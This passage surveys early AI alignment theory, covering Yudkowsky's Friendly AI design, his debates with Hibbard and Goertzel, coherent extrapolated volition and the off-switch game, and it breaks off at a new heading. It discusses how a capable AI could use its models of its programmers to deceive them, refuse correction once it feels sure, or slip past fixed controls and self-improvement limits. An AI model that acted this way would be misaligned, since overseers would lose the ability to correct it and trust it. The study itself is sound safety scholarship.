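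Shapers can also support or undermine one another. Ideas shape people's morality partly by spreading. Most people accept this influence when an idea spreads because it appeals to impartial reasons, but they try to compensate for it when the idea spreads by appealing to hatred or fear. An AI that learned only which ideas people held would miss that people regard some of their own influences as defects.

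Yudkowsky expected two AIs that learned this way from different people to end up closer to each other than their teachers are. If someone keeps asking a person "why?", her answers tend to become more general, because she has to appeal to things her listener shares. Many of the answers will be rationalizations of what she wanted to do anyway. He thought this did no harm, since the AI would learn the impartial justification and not the selfish behaviour it excused. An AI that took people's public reasons seriously would be more altruistic than most of the people who gave them.

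That is a prediction about how people argue, and Yudkowsky gave no experimental evidence for it. It seems plausible for fairness but less so for religion or honour, where asking "why?" may lead two people to different basic principles. He acknowledged that sometimes only people within the same culture share these principles.

Working with shapers is philosophy, and he expected a young AI's attempts at it to be useless, or right by coincidence. The programmers could still let it practise, as long as it gave its guesses very low probabilities and learned from its failures. It would need the basic concept of a shaper much sooner, because without that it can't understand that the programmer has reasons at all.

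### The causes of the AI itself

The programmers also wrote the AI, including the parts that interpret what they tell it. If one of those parts is wrong, the AI may misread every attempt to correct that part. An AI that treats its goals as hypotheses can doubt each one, but it may be unable to represent the possibility that its whole method of forming them is faulty.

Under causal validity semantics, the AI extends this doubt to its own code. It treats a line of code only as evidence that some programmer thought the line was a good idea. If the programmers want the AI to crave ice cream, writing the craving into the code should work no better than typing "we think you should crave ice cream". In both cases the AI considers what they were trying to achieve and how likely they are to be right.

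The AI can then compare itself with what its programmers were trying to build, and propose changes to its design. Yudkowsky wanted this to apply even to causal validity semantics. If the programmers came to regret using it, they should be able to tell the AI, and the AI should ideally rewrite itself without it.

The comparison depends on a rule he thought was built deeply into human thinking: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Suppose radiation flips a bit in the AI's memory and gives it a new goal. An AI with fixed goals would pursue it, but an AI that follows the rule would trace the goal back to the radiation, find nothing there that could justify a goal, and discard it.

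The rule has a more ambitious use in a philosophical crisis, when the AI begins to suspect that its programmers are wrong about its entire purpose and that it would do better to find one alone. The AI got both the idea that it should have a purpose and its standards for judging one from its programmers. If human moral thinking is fundamentally worthless, so is everything the AI would use to replace it. This argument works only on an AI that already wants its goals to have a respectable origin. An arbitrary mind could read the full history of its own creation and not care, and Yudkowsky did not think the argument proved that an AI ought to serve human purposes.

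The rule also has a flaw, which he pointed out himself. Applied strictly, it invalidates every goal. The programmers' reasons came from their upbringing and their evolved minds, these came from simpler organisms, and those came from chemistry. Shortly after the Big Bang there were no valid causes of anything. If there are some now, an invalid cause must at some point have had a valid effect, which the rule forbids.

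Yudkowsky replied that if the rule, strictly applied, invalidates every reason for doing anything, it also invalidates the reason for obeying it. He thought this left room to decide that validity began somewhere, or to use the rule only against errors that the AI can definitely identify. He knew the difficulty well, having once spent a year or two relying on the bare possibility that an objective morality might be found, and he admitted he was still "slightly shaky" on the solution.

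Instead of a foundation, Yudkowsky proposed what he called renormalization, in which the AI uses its whole philosophy to judge each part of that philosophy and the philosophy's history. The AI removes any principle supported only by itself. Human philosophers do something similar, and it is hard to think of a better method. It can catch a bad principle in a mostly good philosophy, but a set of bad principles that supported one another would pass. Yudkowsky conceded that if something deleted the AI's entire philosophy, the historical record of what the programmers had wanted would not restore it. The most he hoped for was that the AI would shut down in an orderly way. The AI can therefore repair its programmers' mistakes only if they got enough right for it to recognize those mistakes.

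### Getting past the particular programmers

An AI that understood one programmer perfectly might end up with her prejudices. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: QUES: CFAI* (2002), a mailing-list post a year after the book, that the book's real question was how to make sure that "it doesn't matter who the programmers are". A self-improving AI might have permanent effects, so a small flaw in its makers could become a permanent flaw in the world. He also thought that a few programmers acting for all of humanity had no right to favour themselves. He proposed a Law of Programmer Symmetry, under which a team should use a method only if it would be comfortable with a different team using it.

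The book's definition of programmer-independence divides a person into layers. The panhuman layer holds the complex mental equipment that practically everyone shares. The Gaussian layer, named after the bell curve, holds differences of degree, such as how strongly someone feels a given emotion. The personality layer holds beliefs, memories and everything else particular to one life. The AI's morality should finally rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers, and on nothing from its programmers' personality layers.

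Yudkowsky imagined combining everyone's preferences. Wishes for everyone's good would reinforce one another because they share an aim, while selfish wishes would be spread thin because each favors a different person. He compared this to the difference between a laser and ordinary light. He thought fairness would survive the process too. If one child wants the whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, giving the first child three-quarters is not a fair compromise, because the even split was already fair.

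The 2002 post describes how an AI might get there from a handful of programmers. It first learns their final judgements, then models the thoughts behind them. Most of what it finds will be specific to one person, but some of it, such as the pleasure people take in helping others, will be common to humans. In its model of a programmer, the AI can change the strength of that emotion to a typical or very high level and show her the resulting moral outlook. If she and her colleagues recognize it as more altruistic than their own, the AI may tentatively reverse its explanation. It first took an interest in altruism because altruism played a part in what the programmers said, but it now thinks that what they say is moral because it is altruistic, and only to that extent. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to learn in the same way to trust the AI's judgement above their own.

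When a mailing-list reader asked what evidence there was for a shared basis of morality, Yudkowsky replied that he claimed only that such a basis exists, and had no specific list. He cited the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that complex adaptations almost always belong to a whole species. Their argument supports the idea that humans share the same equipment for moral thinking, but it doesn't show that people with different upbringings would reach the same conclusions once someone had corrected their errors.

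Adding people's wishes together cancels what each person wants for herself, but a prejudice common to 95 per cent of humanity would build up just as altruism does. Yudkowsky expected the AI to remove factual errors and rationalizations, which might eliminate many such prejudices, though it would need a standard for telling a prejudice from a value. He was willing to accept incomplete agreement if whatever remained undecided mattered far less to any individual than the benefits everyone would share.

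### Staying visible

All of this takes time, and meanwhile the programmers have to be able to see what the AI is doing. Yudkowsky wanted a rule against concealing actions or thoughts from them, and he worked out what the AI must understand in order to follow the rule for its reason. It needs:

- a model of the programmers and of what they currently believe
- within that, a model of their model of the AI
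- the knowledge that they build their model by observing the AI and drawing conclusions
- the ability to recognize a plan that would make their model false or leave something out of it
- the knowledge that they rely on their model to correct the AI.

Suppose the AI notices that a display fault shows one of its running processes as idle. A crude ban on hiding thoughts may not cover this, since the AI hid nothing. An AI with the full set of models can see that the programmers will draw a false conclusion and may fail to correct something, so it tells them about the fault. The same reasoning leads it to leave their means of changing it intact and to avoid presenting data in a way that invites mistakes, so nobody has to list these cases in advance.

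Most of these models would also help the AI deceive its programmers. An AI that knows only about keystrokes can't mislead anyone on purpose, because it doesn't know that people have beliefs. An AI that uses its understanding honestly differs from one that uses it to deceive because it wants the correction that honesty makes possible. If it stops wanting correction, everything else on the list will make it better at deceiving the programmers.

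### When the programmers are horrified

The AI will sometimes understand its programmers well and still think they are wrong. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, invented a conversation about this between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. They discuss dialogues in which an AI horrifies its programmer by setting out to fill the universe with copies of him. Aileen's programmer tells her to treat such horror as a sign that someone built the AI badly, even if she can't see how that could be true.

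Programmers' horror is only a sign that the AI has gone wrong, because they can be horrified for bad reasons. The programmer imagines a selfish team whose AI grows wiser and becomes altruistic, and the team is dismayed to learn it won't rule the world. Aileen asks how this differs from the case of a universe full of copies. He answers that the selfish team would change its mind if it became more intelligent, but the people facing the copies would still object.

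Aileen also asks why she should favor the programmers' judgment at all. The programmer gives two reasons. Aileen is still less intelligent than a human being, so a disagreement is more likely to be her mistake. And if she goes along with programmers who are mistaken, she or they can probably correct the error later, whereas if she refuses when they are right, the error may be impossible to correct.

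If refusing correct programmers would do a hundred times as much harm as deferring to mistaken ones, the ratio in the earlier safeguard example, Aileen should defer unless she is more than 99 per cent sure that she is right. But if deferring would do lasting damage and half as much harm as refusing, she should refuse once she is more than about 67 per cent sure. The rule therefore gives strong protection only while the programmers' mistakes are repairable. It gives much less when the programmers are about to change the AI in a way that would stop it from ever noticing the mistake.

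Aileen says the AIs in the dialogues went wrong because the foundations of their reasoning were faulty. If hers were faulty in the same way, she would be sure she was right, and those foundations would override any rule about deferring. She can help build safeguards in advance, but she doubts that she would act correctly if that happened. The programmer suggests that she always allow some chance that any belief is false, since even the world might have begun five minutes ago. She replies that this helps only slightly, because general doubt gives her no particular reason to turn to the programmers.

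His next suggestion works better. He tells Aileen that all her reasoning depends on what the programmers intended when they made her. If she is right about a particular point, she will probably still see it after cooperating for a while, so she loses little by cooperating. If her reasoning is wrong at its foundations, cooperating gives her the best chance of having it repaired. Aileen accepts this and infers that if the programmers start contradicting what they taught her about recognizing mistakes, just to make her agree, they are more likely to be the ones who are wrong. The programmer confirms this but asks her to assume, until she has had much more practice, that if a programmer is horrified, her design is at fault.

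He also tells her that the rule should lapse when she is mature, and that she should keep it somewhat longer than seems necessary. It should lapse because, as her judgement improves, she will more often be justifiably sure enough to refuse. But an AI with faulty foundations would also become sure, and would mistake its confidence for maturity. Waiting a little longer helps against a small misjudgement but does little against a large one.

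Yudkowsky remarked that anyone having such a conversation would be in a great deal of trouble, since an AI able to follow it should have learned the basics long before. He still called the design "structurally inescapable" because the AI should be able to recognize anything that went wrong as the mistake of a fallible programmer, though his claim covered only the failures he could imagine.

### Slowing down to let people catch up

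An AI could become able to improve itself rapidly before it has learned enough about Friendliness. The timing depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting its code, neither of which is connected to how much it has learned about Friendliness. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to hold back at this point while the programmers caught up, which he called a controlled ascent.

He proposed that a primitive system count the improvements it makes to itself without human approval. If it normally makes about 1,000 improvements a day, it should stop improving itself and call the programmers when the count reaches 50,000. If the count still reaches 51,000, it should save its state and shut down. The program should check the count after every improvement, since a fast machine could change a lot in an hour. The programmers can approve the latest changes at the end of each working day, so the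 limit rarely interrupts them. If they were all away for a fortnight, the limit would still keep the AI from changing beyond recognition.

The counter measures quantity, so it could miss a few very important improvements. A cleverer AI might also notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and treat this as a fault to fix. Such an AI must see a reason to slow down. Yudkowsky's reason was that self-improvement leads to greater Friendliness only if human guidance keeps pace with it. Once growth gets too far ahead of that guidance, the next improvement is more likely to do harm. In his illustrative figures, the value the AI places on further growth drops from +1,000 to −100 at the first limit and to −10,000 at the second. The earlier improvements keep their value, so the AI has no reason to undo them.

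An AI that understood this could also report changes building up in parts of itself that the programmers weren't watching. But it must not yet replace their guidance with predictions of what they would say, because its model of them is still too uncertain. Yudkowsky thought this uncertainty could justify only a temporary delay in using such predictions, since they would eventually become good enough.

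### Past the Bayesian Boundary

The Bayesian Boundary is the point beyond which the AI knows the correct probability of everything its programmers might say, so it learns next to nothing from hearing them say it. Yudkowsky thought the AI would need to follow the few hundred or few thousand interacting elements that make up a high-level description of a human mind, which doesn't require omniscience.

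Crossing the Boundary would be a disaster for an AI that treats its programmers only as a source of statements. It would have every answer they could give but no way to tell whether it was using those answers soundly. A more detailed model of the programmers is supposed to prevent this. Beyond the Boundary, the forces that act on the programmers must also act on the AI. It no longer needs to hear an instruction; if the programmers would have given one for valid reasons, it obeys as though they had.

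Most of the earlier protections no longer apply at this point. Anchors and rules about deferring compensate for ignorance and error, and Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to outgrow them. An AI might wrongly think it had crossed the Boundary, but he considered this no more likely than the opposite mistake, because an AI lacks the human tendency to flatter itself. Waiting a little longer would do almost no harm and would protect against an ordinary misjudgement. He did not say how the AI could detect a model of people that was accurate on every familiar question but wrong on the new ones it will face once its programmers are no longer useful.

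### Which reasons are valid?

The phrase "for valid reasons" is crucial because an AI that followed every prediction of what the programmers would say would reproduce their mistakes. To improve on the programmers, it has to set aside some of their reasons as invalid.

Suppose the AI predicts that a programmer would tell it to abandon a new method of treating the dead so that their organs can save lives. She would object because she believes the method rarely works and because it disgusts her. The AI can check her belief against the evidence. If the method usually works, the AI can discount her first reason without any prior view about morality.

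The disgust is harder because it may be either a leftover reaction that she would be glad to lose or her awareness of something owed to the dead. The AI could predict what she would say about it on reflection. But if she would defend it, the AI must decide whether her defence rests on valid reasons, which is the same question again. It can make some progress by looking for inconsistency. If she condemns rationalization and is plainly rationalizing, her own standards count against her. But this doesn't settle the question if she is consistent, well informed and still disgusted.

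The AI could instead ask what she would think if she were more intelligent, which is how the programmer distinguished the two horrified teams. But elsewhere in the same conversation, Aileen asks him what to do if every human being, once made more intelligent, would become selfish and agree that people not yet born have no value. He tells her, very tentatively, to reject their conclusion. So he doesn't think a reason is valid simply because more intelligent versions of the programmers would accept it. He is also relying on a commitment to altruism he wants the AI to have already.

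In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that the Singularity Institute's guidelines and the book behind them used "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards, and left the programmers or the AI to decide what those words meant. He added that only a superintelligence could sort human minds into panhuman, Gaussian and personality layers, so a definition based on those layers gave no guidance while the AI was still learning.

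In his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky largely granted the point about definitions. He called the book "confessedly incomplete" and said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI receives, and calculations it knows how to carry out. He thought a young AI shouldn't act in the real world at all during its learning period, but that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said.

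Yudkowsky's 2004 paper no longer relied on the undefined words, as Hibbard acknowledged in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). The difficulty now lay in the procedure for working out what someone would want. Yudkowsky observed that a program could replace Fred with a potted plant, read his wishes from the waving of its leaves, and still be labeled as such a procedure. Fred would object, and Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to respect people's own wishes about how to interpret them. This is an improvement because the AI can investigate those wishes. But Fred's wishes about the procedure may also rest on errors, so someone still has to choose where to start. When the results became too uncertain, a young AI was supposed to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

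The AI can therefore apply the test without already knowing which reasons are valid, but only where the programmers' reasons depend on facts or violate their own standards. Those cases probably include most of the mistakes Yudkowsky worried about. In other cases, the AI needs a starting view of what counts as a good reason, which it gets from the programmers. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2002. He wrote that the AI could at first take "normative", his word for what sound thinking would endorse, to mean what the programmers say is normative. It would then study how they make such judgements, and at some point they would acknowledge that its judgement had become better than theirs.

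The programmers' agreement with the AI is good evidence that it is right if it has pointed out a fact they missed or a mistake in their reasoning, because they can check either one. If it has done neither and they simply find its view more attractive than their own, they may have no way to tell whether it has taught them something or merely persuaded them.

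## Early objections and Yudkowsky's turn to all of humanity

In the 2001 design, an AI depends on its programmers for its first idea of what counts as a good reason. Bill Hibbard thought much of the design was unnecessary and that programmers were the wrong people to trust with the rest. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own plans for a general AI, doubted anyone could guarantee that Friendliness would survive repeated self-modification. By 2004, Yudkowsky had changed his mind and wanted the AI to learn from all of humanity.

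### Hibbard on learning, happiness and politics

In its guidelines, the Singularity Institute told designers to build an AI that models the process that created it. This was part of causal validity semantics, under which the AI treats even its own code as the work of fallible people. Hibbard objected in May 2003 that this needs no special provision, because any adequate intelligence models the world, including its makers. He thought the institute had put the requirement into its theory of Friendliness only because its theory of intelligence was inadequate.

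That theory was based on Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard thought sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, were more fundamental. On his account, reasoning develops because learners have to solve problems such as working out which of forty moves led to a win at chess. Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning, not the reverse. He did not address the point about modelling one's makers, which Hibbard made in a bracketed note missing from the text Yudkowsky quoted.

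Hibbard was probably right that a capable AI would learn without special help what its programmers intended. But as the 2001 book had already acknowledged, a mind could know what they intended and not care, so its designers would still have to give it a reason to use what it learned to correct itself.

Hibbard himself proposed in a book that machines should learn their values by reinforcement from human happiness. The idea is attractive because nobody has to define Friendliness first, and because the programmers' happiness counts no more than anyone else's. But a machine has to detect happiness from outward signs. In a 2004 paper that doesn't name Hibbard, Yudkowsky warns that an AI trained to make people smile might end up with a goal it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

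The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, suggested giving an AI several separate reward signals as a partial remedy, because it might find it hard to trick them all at once. Evolution seems to have done something like this in people, who get separate rewards for eating, mating and so on. Petersen conceded that the remedy would probably not work on an AI that can redesign itself, because it could short-circuit the rewards from inside.

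One defender of the institute argued that its guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from other values. If so, someone has to supply the first values, and Hibbard's biggest complaint was about who would supply them.

Yudkowsky had expected any regulations from Congress to be unworkable, and had trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the researchers best able to handle Friendliness. Hibbard replied that the owners of the largest AIs would choose the goals, not the researchers. These AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and the companies and governments that owned them would build in profit or power as the goal. A well-meaning researcher could not prevent this, because a rich organisation could hire him or buy his discovery, and a government could seize it. The guidelines also left words such as "valid"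 and "good" undefined, so these owners could define them to suit themselves. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development.

Yudkowsky answered that there was nothing to fight over. He thought that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. Anyone who could give an AI the values they chose could also give it values representative of humanity, and he found it hard to believe that anyone who understood that much would use the knowledge merely for profit. People without that understanding would not get even the selfish result they wanted, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". He also knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

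This reply depends heavily on how AI develops. Yudkowsky listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, including that AI would improve gradually, that everyone would have similar technology, and that officials could tell whether a design was safe by inspecting it. He rejected all six, but allowed that AI incapable of rapid self-improvement might be a matter for ordinary politics. Goertzel, who joined the discussion, also thought the expected speed of development was a key difference between the two sides.

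Even if the ascent is fast, a team that knew how to make an AI serve everyone could choose to make it serve the team's owners. Hibbard kept to his position. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) called for a broad movement to regulate the motives of machines and so protect social equality. Hibbard (2014) described his instincts as somewhat libertarian but rejected a libertarian approach to powerful AI because competition among AI systems might endanger people.

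### Goertzel and the steadfast machine

Goertzel (2008) worried that an AI might stop being Friendly without anyone intending it. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* describes an AI that starts with one top-level goal, revises its code, and ends up with a different goal as a side effect. Goertzel called this goal drift, though it is now more commonly called value drift. He found new ways to think about the problem but no solution.

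In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel also questioned whether an AI could be "provably Friendly." A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, and somebody would first have to define Friendliness formally. Yudkowsky wanted to prove only that an AI would keep trying to achieve its goal as it rewrote itself, not that the results in the world would be good.

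In *Chinese Parent Theorem*, Goertzel (2010) thought that such a proof might be manageable if a few parts of the AI never changed. He called an AI steadfast if it pursues the same goals over a long period. A friend had told him that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel realized that his design already had one.

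The design became GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture. Goertzel's *GOLEM* (2014) supports it with an "informal but careful argument". GOLEM wraps around another AI and governs how that AI replaces its own programs. According to Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), one operating program controls the system at a time, while a searcher looks for better ones. A predictor estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to various futures, and a goal evaluator scores those futures by how well they fulfil the goal. A metaprogram then installs the candidate with the best prospects.

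Suppose one candidate has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a future that scores 10, and another has a 90 per cent chance of leading to one that scores 6. Each scores 0 otherwise. Their expected scores are 7 and 5.4, so the metaprogram installs the first. The system can also replace its searcher and predictor. A fixed tester rates each new predictor by how well it would have forecast events already in the system's records.

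The AI can therefore become much more intelligent while its goal stays the same. A candidate program with different aims would tend to lose, because the goal evaluator would measure its results against the original goal. That goal includes keeping the architecture, so the AI also has a reason not to remove the fixed parts. This meets Yudkowsky's condition that a component survives self-modification only if the AI's goals favour keeping it.

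Goertzel's 2010 version assumes that the goal evaluator works correctly and that nobody tampers with the hardware. Even then, he had only a conjecture and part of a proof. The design also depends on its predictor. The tester can check forecasts only against the past, but the most important candidates will be cleverer than anything the system has run before, and may create situations unlike any in its records.

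The assumption about the goal evaluator is even more demanding. If the programmers get the goal wrong, GOLEM will preserve their mistake just as it would preserve a good goal, like the AI that refused to give up G3. Goertzel recognized this, and suspected that the really hard problem was to update an AI's goals as the world changes while keeping to their original spirit, which is very subjective. A second evaluator could supervise the first, but it would need a supervisor too. He considered using humanity's combined judgement, but a superhuman AI would influence that judgement, and he expected the goals to evolve in unpredicted directions as a result.

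He also described an adaptive GOLEM, in which every part can change. It would learn more freely but be harder to prove safe. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) quotes his suspicion, offered as an intuition, that if such a system tended towards any particular kind of goal, it would more likely tend towards a compassionate one than towards megalomania or wireheading.

By 2024, Goertzel no longer expected fixed parts to hold in an AI at or above the human level. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, he argued that the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the AI might ask or bribe someone to change the fixed parts. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in 2001. Goertzel now preferred metagoals, which are goals about how to manage one's goals, built into all of the AI's thinking.

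Some of Goertzel's metagoals rely on a theorem about contraction. Suppose each round of revision reduces the distance between any two possible versions of a system by at least a tenth. Repeated revision will then bring every version to the same resting point, but the theorem does not guarantee that this point is a good one. Goertzel only sketched his proofs, and he did not expect a full solution for realistic systems.

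### From a few programmers to everyone alive

In 2004, Yudkowsky thought that keeping a well-specified goal fixed through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory. He found it harder to choose something good for the AI to do, and hardest of all to design a framework for its goals that would not lead it to wipe out humanity by accident. On choosing something good, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes that the AI start by working out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on the parts where people's wishes agree.

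A person's volition, as Yudkowsky uses the term, is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more like the person she wishes to be. When Fred asked for box A but the diamond was in box B, he only needed to know where the diamond was. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to stop Steve from hurting people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. If he would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, the AI concludes from his own standards that his volition does not include killing Steve.

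The extrapolation also has to include how people would influence one another as they matured together, since nobody develops alone. Its results may be unclear in several ways. Yudkowsky called unpredictability "spread", as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He called self-contradiction "muddle", as when she would refuse the banana if she had it and complain if she did not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self.

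A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of treasuring cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill everyone's life with them. Within two days of writing these rules, he decided they might make the starting procedure too hard to change. He wanted humanity's volition to be able to replace the procedure, perhaps with something other than an AI.

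The procedure draws on everyone alive, about six billion people at the time. Yudkowsky considered acting on each person's volition separately, but thought this would permanently fix the rules between individuals, including any mistakes the programmers made in them. A collective procedure could still lead to individual freedom later, but the reverse change would be impossible. An individual procedure would also have to treat infants as individuals, and an infant's own volition might not include growing into a human adult.

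The danger of a collective procedure is a selfish majority. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 per cent of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. A libertarian questioner asked why the AI should not just protect certain rights. Yudkowsky replied that it could learn of those rights only from people who believed in them, and that if he wrote down ten himself, he would get at least three wrong. Declining to specify the rights himself avoids imposing his errors on humanity, but it leaves a minority with little protection if the extrapolation goes badly.

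The programmers keep a few checks. They may switch the AI off, but they may not steer it towards results they prefer. They might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant, broad-minded person who approves or rejects the predicted outcome. That decision carries one bit of information, so the judge's own wishes have little influence. If the first procedure fails, the programmers may try others, but Yudkowsky suggested a limit of about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

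The Last Judge might be horrified by an outcome that was actually good. Yudkowsky observed that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. At some point, the programmers would make a last decision and lose any special role. He did not want them to reach that point until the AI was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI works properly, though at first only the programmers could judge whether it was better.

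In the 2004 version, the AI models humanity directly instead of starting from a handful of programmers, and the programmers' moral opinions carry no more weight than anyone else's. The AI no longer has to separate what a programmer shares with other humans from what is personal, but it has far more people to understand. Yudkowsky hoped that a rough model might sometimes be enough. For example, an AI could be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something, even if it could not identify which people. A very detailed model of someone might itself be a person, and he worried that avoiding such models could bias the results.

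The programmers still choose the starting procedure, and Yudkowsky admitted that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different final results, each the best by its own standard. The design therefore makes the outcome less dependent on the programmers, but not fully independent of them.

### Yudkowsky's verdict on his earlier work

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close", though he could still see the foundations of extrapolated volition in that work. The passage does not name *Creating Friendly AI*, but it describes the book's main problem, how to build a goal system that stays correctable as it rewrites itself. He was harsher in a notice on his website, where he told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

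These verdicts concern the theory as a whole. The 2004 paper does not cover the technical side of Friendly AI, so it does not show which parts of the earlier design Yudkowsky would still have built. In the 2010 discussion *How much of Eliezer's 2001 FAI document is still advocated*, one reader judged the book's design chapters mostly premature speculation, though perhaps a useful step towards something more rigorous. Yudkowsky kept the aim of referring moral questions back to humanity, and he later returned to the problem of correction under the name corrigibility.

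### Would an AI consult its makers anyway?

Hibbard held that values can only come from values. If so, it is unclear how an AI could learn its final goals. Petersen thought that it could, and that learning them would require it to reason about what its makers wanted.

He began with how hard it is to specify even a silly goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The AI needs to know whether staples count, and whether a clip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or breaks when touched. If a paperclip has to be useful for clipping paper, the AI can't turn all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the AI has to work out part of its goal.

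Petersen called the obstacle Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If the AI revises its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal already. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has learned nothing. Petersen proposed coherence as the standard. The AI adjusts its idea of a paperclip, its plans and its beliefs until they fit together, much as a person who wants to be happy gradually decides what happiness would consist of.

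An AI that plans ahead also needs its later versions to pursue the same goal. Because software is easy to copy and rewrite, there may be no fact about whether a later version is the same AI or a descendant. Petersen thought this hardly matters as long as the later version continues the same line of purposes. He argued that the AI's makers began that line, so their reasons for wanting paperclips help determine what its goal is, and they presumably wanted useful ones. Because the makers' purposes are connected with other people's, the AI would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen considered close to both ethical reasoning and coherent extrapolated volition.

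The main objection is that an AI can be coherent without caring what its makers wanted. Petersen himself cited the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. He hoped that an AI's beliefs about identity would rule out such a character, but it is doubtful that his argument extends from an AI's successors back to its predecessors. A planning AI has a reason to care about its successors' goals, because they will affect whether its own goal is achieved. It has no similar reason to care about its predecessors' goals. It could settle on whatever coherent meaning of "paperclip" was easiest to satisfy, knowing that its makers had meant something else.

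Petersen also conceded that some goals might be simple enough to need no learning, such as maximizing the number of objects of an exact alloy, shape and size. He estimated about a 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical. Programmers who want better odds would have to make their intentions count as evidence about the AI's goal from the start, as Yudkowsky had tried to do with external reference semantics.

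## Why deference fades as the AI learns

Petersen hoped that an AI would consult its makers' purposes of its own accord. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, would rather design it to do so. He proposes a machine that aims only to satisfy people's preferences but starts out unsure what those are, which gives it a reason to watch people, ask them questions and let them switch it off. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics works in much the same way, but Russell and his colleagues expressed the idea mathematically, so one can calculate how strong the machine's reason to defer is and when it disappears.

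### Assistance games

They call their model an assistance game. A human and a robot, which can be any AI system, both work towards the human's goal, but only the human knows at the start what it is. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define it, a game consists of:

- the possible states of the world
- the actions open to each player
- the chance that a given pair of actions will turn one state into another
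- the goals the human might have, and a reward function that scores actions under each goal
- starting probabilities for the states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

At each step the human acts first. The robot sees what she did, uses Bayes' theorem to update its probabilities for her possible goals, and then acts. Both receive the same reward, so the robot gains nothing by defeating her, and they can disagree only because they know different things. She may also choose an action partly for what it will teach the robot. Solving the game means finding the pair of strategies with the highest expected total reward. This is usually too hard to compute because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. Most of the results therefore concern very small games.

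### What waiting is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. She knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act immediately, without consulting her, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

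A rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is max(U, 0). On average that is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. A robot that doesn't wait can do no better than the larger of E[U] and 0. But max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than either E[U] or 0:

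E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

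The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot learns. If the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10p and acting is worth 20p − 10, so waiting gains 10(1 − p) over acting. That is 4 points when the robot is 60 per cent sure, 1 point at 90 per cent and a tenth of a point at 99 per cent. The gain is never negative, so if the human is infallible, the robot's reason to keep its off switch weakens, but it never has a reason to disable it.

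The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. If the switch were controlled by something unrelated to U, such as lightning, waiting would give the robot a random mixture of acting and being switched off. The expected value of that mixture can't be higher than that of the better option.

### When people make mistakes

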